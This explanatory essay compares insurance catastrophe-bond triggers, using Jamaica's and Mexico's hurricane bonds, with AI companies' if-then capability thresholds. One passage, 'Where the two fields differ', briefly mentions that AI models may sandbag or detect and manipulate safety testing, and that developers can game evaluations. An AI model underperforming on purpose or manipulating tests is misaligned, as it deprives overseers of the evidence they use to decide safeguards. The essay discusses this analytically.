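# Designing objective triggers for AI safety commitments: lessons from parametric insurance and catastrophe bonds

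## What are objective triggers, and what do insurers and AI developers use them for?

An objective trigger is a condition set in advance, together with the response that must follow once the condition is met. It counts as objective if outsiders can check it without relying on the word of anyone with a stake in the result. Insurers began using such triggers in earnest in the 1990s, mostly for weather and natural disasters. Since 2023, AI companies have used conditions of a similar form to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards.

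In May 2026 the World Bank issued a bond that gives the government of Jamaica $200 million of cover against hurricanes for four seasons. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), a case study of the deal, describes a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding waters, each with an air-pressure threshold. If a storm's track crosses a box while the pressure at the storm's centre is below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives money without anyone having to assess the damage. Lower pressure, which generally means a stronger storm, brings a larger payment.

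Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, a model that can give a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat must have stronger safeguards against misuse before release. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a very similar condition for people with something like an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the wording may change.

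The Jamaican contract and the OpenAI policy both require somebody to do a stated thing if a measured quantity, called the index, passes a stated level. But no instrument can measure whether help was "meaningful" in the way a barometer can measure whether pressure fell below a given figure.

### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Ordinary insurance, or indemnity insurance, pays for the policyholder's actual loss, so after a disaster the insurer has to find out what the damage was. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Indexing the Future* reports that after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, owners filed notices of loss and many had to list their belongings item by item. The process can be slow, and it varies between insurers. After an earlier fire in Colorado, one family got prompt help while another spent a long time on paperwork. The benefit of assessing each loss is that the payment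 bears some relation to the damage.

Parametric insurance pays when an index crosses a stated level, whatever the actual loss, so the insurer does not need to assess damage. The index might be rainfall at a particular weather station, ground shaking or wind speed. Energy companies were early customers because a warm winter cuts their sales and can be measured with a thermometer. Mexico started a subsidised rainfall-based scheme for farmers in 2003, and Caribbean governments set up a shared fund in 2007 to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, parametric premiums worldwide reached an estimated $16.2 billion in 2024.

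A catastrophe bond gets the money for such cover from investors. Its buyers lose some or all of their principal, which goes to the insured party, if a stated disaster trigger is met. In the Jamaican case the money moves as follows:

1. Investors pay the World Bank $200 million for the bond.
2. Jamaica pays the World Bank an insurance premium.
3. The World Bank pays the investors a floating market rate of interest, a small funding margin, and a further 6.75 percent a year for bearing the hurricane risk.
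4. If no storm meets the trigger before the bond matures in May 2030, the investors get their $200 million back.
5. If a storm does meet it, the World Bank repays the investors less and passes the difference to Jamaica.

The payout function converts an index reading into an amount of money. In Jamaica's bond, it is a sliding scale from 30 to 100 percent of the principal. According to the World Bank's case study, the chance of any payout is 3.86 percent a year and the chance of a full one is 1.08 percent. Investors are expected to lose an average of 2.48 percent a year, or about $5 million. The risk margin is $13.5 million a year, according to the terms the World Bank (2026) published when it priced the bond, so investors expect to earn well over twice what they lose on average. Jamaica accepts those terms because it needs the cash in a very bad year.

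In return for the premium, Jamaica gets a fast payout. When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, an earlier $150 million bond was in force. The contract named a calculation agent to work out whether the trigger had been met. According to the World Bank (2025), this was an outside firm, AIR Worldwide, which used the storm's path and central pressure as recorded by the US National Hurricane Center. Nine days after landfall, AIR Worldwide confirmed that Jamaica was due the full amount. Investors also benefit, because they don't have to trust the insured party's own account of its losses.

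The drawback is the risk that the trigger will not match the harm it stands for, which insurers call basis risk. A year earlier, in July 2024, Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in Jamaica, but the same bond paid nothing. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's, a firm that models disaster risk, said the pressure had been one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. Beryl was a missed event, in which the harm occurs but the trigger is not met. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the trigger is met without the harm. The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, treats basis risk as something buyers accept in return for a fast payout under fixed rules, and wants actuaries to show them before they sign where the trigger and the harm are likely to diverge.

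Michael Bennett of the World Bank put it more bluntly to Fortune: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." That is surely right about the contract, which covers Jamaica against low pressure in certain boxes. But Jamaica bought the cover because hurricanes damage houses and roads, and a designer can't tie the payout much more closely to that damage without sending people to inspect it, which takes time and invites disputes. Jamaica can accept the mismatch between payout and damage partly because it uses the bond only for the rarest and worst storms and also has budget reserves, credit lines arranged in advance and cover from the Caribbean fund.

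### If-then commitments for AI models

The AI counterpart is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place, or to delay, if a model reaches a specified capability. The first such company policies appeared in late 2023, and Anthropic dates the first version of its own to September of that year. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the standard introduction in September 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Although dated, Karnofsky's paper remains the clearest account of what the companies were trying to do.

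A commitment in Karnofsky's sense has three parts: a "tripwire" capability at which the commitment applies (now more often called a capability threshold), mitigations that a developer must have in place for any model with that capability, and a delay if the mitigations aren't ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. According to the paper's notes, the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

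If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (its learned numbers) well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy of it. Karnofsky adds that the developer would probably have to pause development earlier, at the first signs that a model is getting close to this capability.

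How would anyone know? The decisive experiment would hand novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky goes through the substitutes in order of falling realism:

- laboratory tasks that use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one;
- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model, which show where in the process advice helps most;
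- sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

Most tests in 2024 were question-and-answer tests. These are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, while a model that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky proposes acting when a test gives a warning, and setting the warning level below the level thought dangerous to leave a safety buffer. How much a failed test shows also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, because a capable model can look weak if testers don't try hard enough.

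Karnofsky thought the format could appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon would get safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never would be agreeing to little more than testing. The format also gives a company a date to plan towards. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation. The paper describes the effort as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that the tests then in use might look misguided within a year or two. It also accepts that companies might include an escape clause in case a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

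That last worry has since changed the policies. In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations for the industry and declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable and asks for legislation that would include speed limits. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that same month.

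### How the parts correspond

The table compares the 2026 Jamaican bond with OpenAI's condition on biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is an inference that neither the World Bank nor OpenAI makes.

| Part | Jamaica's bond | OpenAI's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it stands for | Hurricane damage to the country | Biological or chemical attacks by non-state groups |
| Index | Central pressure of a storm inside a grid box | Results of capability tests, together with expert judgement |
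| Level | A pressure figure for each of 19 boxes | "Meaningful" help to a novice, beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Who measures | Moody's RMS, as calculation agent | OpenAI staff; an internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide |
| Response | Payment of 30 to 100 percent of $200 million | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Source of funds or force | Investors' principal, paid in at the start | The company's own decision, with oversight from a board committee |

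The correspondence is weakest for the index and the level. Jamaica's contract has one source of basis risk, the gap between pressure and damage, while OpenAI's condition has two. A test score may be a poor guide to what the model can help a novice do, and that ability may be a poor guide to whether anyone carries out an attack. OpenAI also states its threshold as a capability rather than a score, so someone has to judge when the scores are enough to show the capability. The bond requires no such judgement once the Hurricane Center has published its figures.

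### Where the two fields differ

Jamaica cannot lower the pressure inside a hurricane, and the hurricane does not react to being measured, but an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", meaning a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in a test than in real use, and Anthropic's policy takes into account that models may increasingly detect and manipulate testing. The developer can also affect the result, since it picks the tests and decides how hard to push the model. This leaves room for gaming, which means changing the reading, the rule or its interpretation without changing the danger.

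Insurers also have records of past storms. They can run a century of storms through a proposed grid to see which would have triggered a payout, and this history lets them put a figure like 3.86 percent on a contract. Nobody has a comparable history of AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI disasters, gives the missing record as one of two reasons insurers cannot cover them now; the other is the size of the possible losses. The proposal prices its bonds from an assumed expected loss of 2 percent a year, which is close to the Jamaican 2.48 percent but is a guess. It adds a heavy surcharge for uncertainty, which brings the developer's annual payment to between 10 and 14 percent of the sum insured. For capability thresholds, the lack of a record means that evidence will often show neither that risk is low nor that it is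 high.

Timing makes this worse. A storm trigger responds to a disaster that is already happening, so people discover its mistakes quickly. After Beryl, everyone could see the damage and the missing payment. A capability threshold is supposed to take effect before any harm occurs. If a company sets it too high, nobody may notice the mistake until an attack. If the company sets it too low, nobody may ever notice, because a year without attacks could also mean that the safeguards worked.

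Investors in a catastrophe bond pay in their principal on the first day, so the $150 million was already available when Hurricane Melissa met the trigger. An AI company that reaches its own threshold has to build the safeguards or give up revenue that a finished model could soon earn. The closest equivalent to collateral in an if-then commitment is building the safeguards ahead of time, as Karnofsky hoped companies would, but no outside party holds them.

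Little of the literature compares the two kinds of trigger directly. Writers on AI and insurance mostly ask how to compensate people after an AI system has done harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, and that anything much larger is almost uninsurable. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, as a case where parametric triggers failed to match real losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the finding most relevant to capability thresholds, that no market in AI catastrophe bonds has formed because there is no accepted trigger for one. An outage at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not track what policyholders lose, but these are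 public events with a date and a duration, which makes them far easier to observe than a model's ability to help a novice build a weapon.

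## How is an insurance trigger written so that outsiders can check it?

Ideally, anyone could calculate a catastrophe bond's payout from the contract and published storm data. Jamaica's bond comes close, but many others don't, because trigger designers have to choose between a quantity that follows the loss closely and one that outsiders can observe.

### What the payment depends on

Designers can choose from five main types of trigger. An indemnity trigger bases the payout on the insured party's own losses, as ordinary insurance does. Tradewynd Re, a $500 million bond from 2014 that included Mexican risks, worked this way, according to Verisk's *How Mexico Could Benefit from Industry Catastrophe Loss Aggregation*. No other trigger follows the loss as closely. But investors have to wait while the insurer settles its claims, and they can't inspect its books. They also depend on the insurer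 to be strict with claimants when the investors' money is at stake.

Under an industry-loss trigger, a reporting agent estimates what a disaster cost all the insurers in a market, and that total decides the payment. A single insurer can't move the total much unless it has a large share of the market. But it takes on basis risk, because its own losses may be worse than average. Verisk has an interest in these triggers because it owns the main reporting agent, Property Claim Services. It argues that a commercial agent follows a set method and knows that money depends on its figure, but concedes that the estimate can take slightly longer than a parametric reading.

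A modelled-loss trigger starts from physical measurements such as a storm's track. The calculation agent feeds these into a computer model that the parties have agreed in advance, and the model's estimate of the damage decides the payment. The Philippines' $225 million bond of 2019 is an example, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 123-124*, an entry in a trade site's directory of such deals. The model can take account of where the buildings are, and nobody has to visit them. Neither side can alter the estimate after the disaster, but an outsider can't reproduce it without the software.

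A parametric trigger, like Jamaica's, uses a physical measurement directly. It is quick and hard to manipulate, though somebody might interfere with an instrument. A parametric index combines many measurements in a formula, for example by adding up wind speeds at fifty weather stations and giving more weight to stations near expensive property. The index matches the actual damage more closely, and outsiders can recalculate it if they have the weights. However, it depends on more instruments, any of which may fail.

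In practice these categories overlap. Verisk lists Blue Danube, a 2012 bond, under modelled loss, but Allianz (2012), the insurer it protected, described it as having a "modified industry loss trigger". The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that many parametric products have moved from simple readings towards simulations. One firm, Demex, fits a model to insurers' past claims, then uses it to convert observed weather into a modelled loss. This matches payouts more closely to the buyer's losses, but the buyer has to take more on trust.

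A trigger can be hard to check even when its data are public. The World Bank's pandemic bond used case and death counts that anyone could look up, but its conditions were so complicated that Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* needed three rounds of corrections and clarifications within a week.

### The parts of a trigger clause

Mexico's 2012 MultiCat bond is a good example because its trigger clause was short and a hurricane later tested nearly every part of it. The bond provided $315 million of cover against earthquakes and hurricanes (World Bank, *Mexico Launches Second Catastrophe Bond to Provide Coverage Against Earthquakes and Hurricanes*, 2012). The beneficiary, the government's disaster fund FONDEN, bought insurance from the Mexican insurer Agroasemex. Agroasemex passed the risk to Swiss Re, which passed it to a Cayman Islands company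 that sold the bond to investors. A vague trigger could have left one of these companies owing money that it couldn't collect from the next.

The table breaks down the trigger for Class C, the $100 million portion that covered Pacific hurricanes. The levels come from the World Bank's *Mexico MultiCat Bond* (2013). Most of the other terms come from the deal record in Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico Ltd. (Series 2012-1)* and from Artemis' reports on the storm.

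| Element | Class C of the MultiCat bond |
|---|---|
| Covered event | A Pacific hurricane |
| Index | Lowest central pressure while the storm is inside the box |
| Named data source | The US National Hurricane Center's "best track", its reconstruction of a storm's path and strength |
| Place | One box along Mexico's Pacific coast, starting just offshore |
| Time window | About three years, to 4 December 2015 |
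| Level at which payment starts | 932 millibars |
| Level at which payment is complete | 920 millibars |
| Payout function | Half the principal, then all of it |
| Calculation agent | AIR Worldwide |
| Rule for revised data | Wait for the Hurricane Center's final report |
| Fallback | After a time limit, use the Center's first figures |
| Reset of levels between years | None; one set of levels for the whole term |

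AIR, the calculation agent for Jamaica's 2021 bond, was independent mainly in the sense that the contract left it almost nothing to decide. The bond's terms, reproduced in Oblible's *Bond IBRD-Global 0% ( XS2368221680 ) in USD*, required AIR to use the named source's figures and did not oblige it to check them. Its findings were final unless somebody notified the World Bank of a "manifest error" in writing within three business days. Investors had no right to take action against AIR, and the World Bank agreed to cover the firm against certain claims. AIR also worked for the World Bank and the banks selling the bond, and was free to do other business with them.

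Scientists revise their measurements, so a contract needs a rule about which version counts. It can use the first figure, which comes sooner, or the final one, which is more accurate. MultiCat combined the two by waiting for the final figure up to a deadline. After Hurricane Odile in September 2014, early data suggested that Class C would pay, but the Hurricane Center's report of 19 December put the pressure at landfall at 941 millibars, well above the level at which payments would start. AIR ruled four days later that nothing was due, so nearly all of the three-month wait was for the data.

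Newer contracts allow for such delays. Oblible's *Obligation IBRD-Global 12.2% ( XS2809694198 ) en USD* reproduces the final terms of Mexico's 2024 Pacific hurricane bond. Under those terms, the maturity date is postponed a month at a time if Mexico has given notice of a storm and AIR hasn't yet reported on it. Without this rule, investors could get their money back before the calculation was finished.

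The same document shows how detailed fallback rules can be. Part of the interest follows SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. If the Federal Reserve Bank of New York corrects the published figure on the same day, the corrected figure is used. If it publishes no figure, the paying bank recalculates one from daily rates. If the rate is abolished, the document lists replacements in order, and only the last leaves the choice to the World Bank.

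Resets matter most when the thing insured changes during the contract. An insurer may sell many more policies in its second year, which would make the first year's trigger level too low. The modelling firm can recalculate the level to keep the risk to investors roughly the same. Lane Financial (2018) lists several bonds from 2012 and 2013 with the label "Reset 2014", but lists MultiCat's Atlantic hurricane class without it.

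### Hurricane Patricia

Patricia reached the coast of Jalisco on the evening of 23 October 2015, six weeks before the bond was due to mature. Ten minutes after landfall, the Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Patricia Tropical Cyclone Update* (Blake and Stewart, 2015) estimated the central pressure at 920 millibars, exactly the level for full payment.

Press reports differed on what that meant. Insurance Journal (2015) wrote that a full payment required a pressure below 920. A week later, Insurance Journal's *Mexico Catastrophe Bond Likely to Pay on Hurricane Patricia's Losses* (2015) reported the rating agency S&P's view that a reading of 920 or below would trigger full payment and that readings from 921 to 932 would pay half. The World Bank's summary of the terms gives 920 as the edge of both steps. If the reading inside the box had been exactly 920, $50 million would have depended on whether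 the terms for full payment said "below" or "below or equal to".

The Center's final report came out in early February 2016. Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi (2016), in *Hurricane Patricia*, concluded that the storm had weakened faster than anyone realised at the time, and raised the landfall pressure to 932 millibars. They had three ground readings close to the point of landfall:

- 934.2 millibars at an automated weather station on the coast;
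- 937.8 from a storm chaser a couple of nautical miles inland, at the edge of the eye;
- 941.0, after adjustment to sea level, at another station about a mile from the first.

They inferred the central pressure from these and gave its uncertainty as 2 to 3 millibars.

ICLG, a legal guide, attributes the payment that followed to the landfall pressure of 932 millibars in ICLG's *Insurance and Reinsurance* (2018), and Verisk does much the same. But the contract used the lowest pressure anywhere in the box, which began offshore, where the storm was still stronger. Artemis' *NHC's Patricia pressure uncertainty could be unhelpful for MultiCat* describes the method, which goes as follows:

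1. Take the best-track entries on either side of the edge of the box. These were 878 millibars at 18:00 UTC and 932 at landfall, at 23:00.
2. Assume that the pressure rose in a straight line between them, by 54 millibars in five hours.
3. Find where the storm's track crossed into the box, and read the pressure off the line at that point. Patricia was weakening, so this was also the lowest pressure inside the box.
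4. Compare the result with the two levels.

Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* reports that one of the site's contacts calculated a pressure of about 923 millibars. AIR ruled that half of the principal, $50 million, was due.

The result was sensitive to the landfall estimate. If 923 is right, the storm was five-sixths of the way from the earlier entry to landfall when it entered the box, so the calculation can be rerun with other figures. With the first landfall estimate of 920 and the same earlier entry, the reading would be about 913 millibars, and Mexico would have received the full $100 million. Moving the final estimate up or down by 3 millibars gives readings from 920.5 to 925.5. The payment would still be half, but only narrowly at the lower end, where it would matter whether AIR rounded to the nearest whole number.

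The straight line was a simplification. A research aircraft's measurement at 20:44 UTC, which isn't among the best-track entries, supported a central pressure of about 903 millibars. A line from that measurement to landfall gives about 921 millibars at the edge of the box, one millibar above the level for full payment. The method is still defensible because outsiders can repeat it using only the published table. A rule that let AIR choose the most informative measurements might have been more accurate, but the parties would have had to trust AIR's choice.

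Robert Muir-Wood, writing for RMS (2017), argued that if the storm chaser's reading had been the only one, it would have set the official landfall pressure and the bond would not have paid. That seems wrong under the method described above, because a landfall pressure of 937.8 still gives a pressure of about 928 at the edge of the box, and the bond would have paid half the principal. His general warning that one private observer can affect the official figure where instruments are scarce is better supported. He ends by asking what would happen if that observer also owned some of the bond.

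The process took about three and a half months. Artemis heard that a time limit was close to expiring, after which the Hurricane Center's first figures would have applied. After Odile, S&P had expected a decision within 120 days, according to Artemis' *Fate of MultiCat Mexico 2012 should be known within 120 days*. If the same limit ran from Patricia's landfall, the final report arrived a little over two weeks before it expired. A slightly longer delay at the Center could therefore have doubled the payment for the same storm. Before the report, investors had been trading the notes at about 20 percent of face value, according to Artemis' *NHC puts Patricia landfall at 932mb, suggests 50% MultiCat loss at least*, and anyone who bought at that price kept a claim to 50 percent.

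Jamaica's contracts settle faster. When it issued the first of them, the World Bank (2021) advertised a reporting feature that would produce a payout calculation within weeks. The calculation after Hurricane Melissa took nine days, so it presumably used early figures rather than a final report, which took more than three months for Odile and Patricia. Settling this quickly means that later revisions to the figures cannot change the payout. On Patricia's early figures, Mexico would have received twice as much for a storm that did most of its damage in a sparsely populated area.

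### Payment in steps or on a straight line

Let P be the lowest central pressure inside the box, S the level at which payment starts and F the level at which it is complete. For MultiCat, S is 932 millibars and F is 920. On S&P's reading of the contract, the payout function has two steps:

- if P is above S, investors lose nothing;
- if P is above F but not above S, they lose 50 percent of the principal;
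- if P is at or below F, they lose 100 percent.

A straight line replaces the middle step with a proportion:

share paid = (S − P) / (S − F)

The share is still zero above S and 100 percent at or below F. Some contracts add a minimum payment m, which applies as soon as the storm reaches the starting level:

share paid = m + (1 − m) × (S − P) / (S − F)

At Patricia's reading of about 923 millibars, the stepped schedule pays 50 percent, or $50 million. The simple linear schedule pays (932 − 923) / (932 − 920) = 9/12, which is 75 percent, or $75 million. If the linear schedule also had the 30 percent minimum of Jamaica's current bond, it would pay 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5 percent, or $82.5 million.

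A sliding scale reduces the most that can depend on a single millibar, but it makes every millibar between 932 and 920 worth disputing. Under the steps, a fall from 921 to 920 adds $50 million to the payout, while under the simple line each millibar adds about $8.3 million. Patricia's range of 920.5 to 925.5 would have given a payout anywhere from about $54 million to $96 million under the simple line, and $50 million throughout under the steps. Steps are better when the reading is likely to fall well inside one of them and worse when it falls near an edge, but nobody can know in advance which will happen.

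Mexico has since divided its payouts into smaller steps. Its 2017 bonds could pay 25, 50 or 100 percent for storms, according to Artemis. A later version started paying at a pressure of 935 millibars, and Hurricane Otis came ashore near Acapulco at 923 millibars in October 2023. Insurance Journal's *Otis Likely to Be One of Costliest Hurricanes for Mexico Insurance Market* (2023) reported early payout estimates of 25 to 50 percent for the $125 million Pacific class. Mexico received $60 million, according to the World Bank (2024).

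### Judgment before the event

After Hurricane Patricia, AIR only had to apply a formula to a published table. Most of the judgment had gone into choosing the formula and its numbers three years earlier.

AIR's model gave Class C a 5.69 percent chance a year of reaching the first pressure level, at which investors would lose half their principal, and a 3.02 percent chance of reaching the second, at which they would lose all of it. Investors would therefore lose an average of 0.5 × (5.69 − 3.02) + 3.02, or about 4.36 percent of their principal a year. The historical record suggested a lower risk. S&P counted only two storms between 1949 and 2004 that would have reached the first level, or about 3.6 percent a year, and neither would have cost investors more than half their principal.

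The model may still be the better guide, since two storms are a small sample and records from the early decades are poor. But the gap shows how much the estimates depend on the modeller. In the Jamaican prospectus, AIR acknowledged that there was no scientific consensus on such models, that some of its assumptions were subjective, and that other credible models could give materially different results. It also kept some assumptions confidential. An outsider could check whether Patricia met the trigger, but not fully check the probabilities that investors had used to decide whether 7.5 percent a year was a fair return for the risk.

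Drawing the box also required judgment. It stretched for well over a thousand miles, and a given pressure counted the same anywhere inside it, whether the storm was heading for a city or for empty coast. Muir-Wood thought this was a serious weakness, because most of what a storm could damage was in a few widely separated cities. Jamaica's grid can match the trigger more closely to what is at risk, but somebody has to decide how bad a storm must be in each box. The exact position of an edge can matter too. Based on the positions in the best track, Patricia would have triggered the full payment if MultiCat's box had started only about seven kilometres farther out to sea.

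None of these choices has a single correct answer, but the parties can see what they are agreeing to if they test the clause on difficult cases before they sign. You's recommendation is that actuaries test the trigger's design, validate its data sources and review the calculation method. For MultiCat, a test using a storm whose pressure the Hurricane Center later revised would have shown how much money could depend on the date of the Center's final report.

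## How often do insurance triggers miss the loss they stand for?

A trigger can pay out in a year without a loss, or fail to pay in a year with one, even if everyone agrees on the index reading and the payout arithmetic. To estimate how often this happens, an insurer needs records of index readings and losses for the same years. It also has to define what counts as a loss, which people dispute more than the arithmetic.

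Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, considers a farmer who either suffers a loss of a fixed size or doesn't, and who holds a policy that either pays or doesn't. Let p be the chance of a loss, q the chance of a payment, and r the chance of a loss with no payment. Those three numbers fill in every cell:

| | Policy doesn't pay | Policy pays |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | r (missed event) | p − r |
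| No loss | 1 − q − r | q + r − p (false alarm) |

Let p be the chance of a loss, q the chance that the policy pays, and r the chance that a loss occurs and the policy doesn't pay. If there is a loss, the chance that the policy fails to pay is r / p. If there is no loss, the chance that it pays anyway is (q + r − p) / (1 − p). Funders may care more about the share of payments that go to people who lost nothing, which is (q + r − p) / q.

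A policy can do well on one of these rates and badly on another. In one of Clarke's examples, p and q are both 1/3 and r is 1/9. Over 90 years, the farmer would have 30 losses, and the policy would pay for 20 of them and also pay in 10 of the 60 years without a loss. In another example, losses occur one year in 20 and payments one year in five. That policy misses only one loss in 50, partly because it pays four times as often as losses occur, but about three-quarters of its payments are false alarms.

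### Why a cautious buyer may refuse index cover

Ordinary insurance appeals most to people who are most afraid of a loss. Clarke shows that index insurance can work the other way round. Suppose that a farmer has $150 and may lose $100, and that the policy is the one that misses a third of losses. Suppose also that the premium is one and a half times what the policy pays out on average, so full cover costs $50. The farmer ends up with the following amounts:

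| | No insurance | Ordinary insurance at the same price | Index insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, index policy pays | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Loss, index policy doesn't pay | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| No loss, index policy doesn't pay | $150 | $100 | $100 |
| No loss, index policy pays | $150 | $100 | $200 |

Ordinary insurance raises the farmer's worst outcome from $50 to $100, but index insurance lowers it to $0, because the farmer can pay the premium, lose the crop and receive no payout. A farmer who cared only about the worst outcome would not buy index insurance at any price above zero. A farmer who didn't mind risk wouldn't buy it at this price either, because it costs more than it pays out on average. Only farmers between these extremes might want it, so under the usual assumptions about preferences, demand rises and then falls as farmers become more risk-averse.

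Clarke also derives a price above which no risk-averse person should buy. Let m be the premium divided by the average payout. Buying nothing is best whenever

q × m ≥ 1 − r / p

The left side is the premium for each dollar of cover, and the right side is the share of losses for which the policy pays. If the premium is higher than that share, the policy makes the farmer poorer on average even in years with a loss. In the example, the premium reaches this limit at m = 2. Even at m = 1.8, Clarke calculates that the farmer should insure at most 5.4 percent of the loss, assuming that people grow more willing to take a given risk as they get richer.

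To see whether real policies do better, Clarke matched maize yields with the payouts that weather policies would have made, using 261 pairs of figures from one unnamed developing country. No risk-averse farmer there should have paid more than 1.75 times the average payout. An earlier study had calculated prices for some unsubsidised Indian policies, and all of them cost at least that much. Economists had wondered why only 5 to 10 percent of households in the Indian trials bought cover, and why the most cautious seemed to buy least. Some had blamed poor understanding or lack of cash. Clarke's result suggests that many farmers may have been right not to buy, though this applies a limit from one country's maize to policies sold in another.

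Buyers should look for more than a low rate of mismatch. Lichtenberg and Iglesias extend the analysis to farmers who can choose the level at which the policy pays. They find that risk-averse farmers prefer cover aimed at catastrophes, and that the best choice of level may increase basis risk.

Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* gives the risk margin on Jamaica's 2024 hurricane bond as 7 percent a year and the expected loss as 1.5 percent, a multiple of 4.7. That multiple looks far worse than those of the Indian policies, but the cover costs only 7 cents a year per dollar. Since any payout would be at least 30 percent of the principal, the bond would pass Clarke's test even if it missed three in four of the disasters it was meant for. Passing means that a cautious government could reasonably buy the cover, not that the cover is a good purchase.

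### A level meant for rarer storms

The table sets out five disasters that tested three insurance schemes.

| Disaster | Condition for payment | Reading | Harm | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Beryl, Jamaica, 2024 | Central pressure at or below a level set for each box, 950 and 940 millibars on its likely path | 959 to 965 millibars | About $200 million | None |
| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, 2025 | The same bond | 892 millibars at landfall | $12.2 billion | $150 million |
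| Drought, Malawi, 2016 | More than 1.39 million people affected, according to a model | 20,594 people, later corrected to 2 million | 6.5 million people in need of food | None at first, then $8.1 million |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 2018 | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Over 2,000 deaths, but too few in any second country | Over 3,000 cases | None from the bonds |
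| COVID-19, 2020 | Size, spread and growth conditions, and a 12-week wait | All conditions met by 31 March, confirmed in mid-April | A pandemic | $195.84 million |

Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. The pressures in the table come from Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, which also reports that the next box along had a trigger level of 960 millibars. Beryl was strong enough to meet that level but didn't enter the box, and it was too weak to meet the levels set for the boxes it did enter. A fund manager quoted by Insurance Journal counted six boxes on the path, but agreed that the storm hadn't reached the required pressure in any of them.

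In *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, Meenan estimates that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres farther north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Muir-Wood's estimate that the pressure was one or two millibars too high for a payout looks too small by comparison.

Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions*, think this was a failure. They object that a storm can do widespread damage without meeting the exact condition in any single box, and note that Jamaica was paying $10.5 million a year for the cover. The official estimate of Beryl's damage and loss was 32.2 billion Jamaican dollars, or 1.1 percent of GDP, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024).

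Meenan argues that Beryl wasn't a case of basis risk. The bond had a modelled 2.34 percent chance of paying out in any year, or about once in 42 years. Relative to GDP, Beryl was about the fifth most costly storm in 25 years, which makes it closer to a one-in-five-year event. Jamaica also had enough money from other sources. Meenan estimates the government's own costs at between $85 million and $200 million. To cover them, it had reserves, $26.9 million from the Caribbean fund and a $207 million credit line that it seems not to have used.

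Meenan also cites a statement Jamaica's finance ministry made after the storm, that it had never expected every storm to trigger every instrument. This is weak evidence, because the ministry had just spent public money on the bond and had a strong reason to defend it. The ministry's *World Bank settles catastrophe bond issued on behalf of the Government* is more persuasive because it predates the storm, and in it the minister linked the cover to a direct hit by a high-intensity hurricane.

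Meenan seems right about what Jamaica bought. Beryl counts as a missed event if "loss" means serious damage, but non-payment was correct if it means damage on a scale seen once in several decades. A seller could excuse almost any missed payment, though, by saying afterwards that the loss wasn't large enough. The parties therefore need to define the loss in writing before the event, as they do with the trigger.

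Melissa was the direct hit the minister had described. It crossed the island and still had a pressure of about 921 millibars when it left the north coast. World Bank (2025) put the physical damage at $8.8 billion. Jamaica Observer (2026) reported a later official total, including other losses and costs, of $12.2 billion, or 56.7 percent of GDP.

The bond's $150 million was about 1.2 percent of that. The trigger worked, and the payment was small because Jamaica had bought only that much cover. A two-by-two table would record Melissa as a success without showing how small the payment was. If the bond had paid out for Beryl, even the minimum payout would have covered more than a fifth of the loss.

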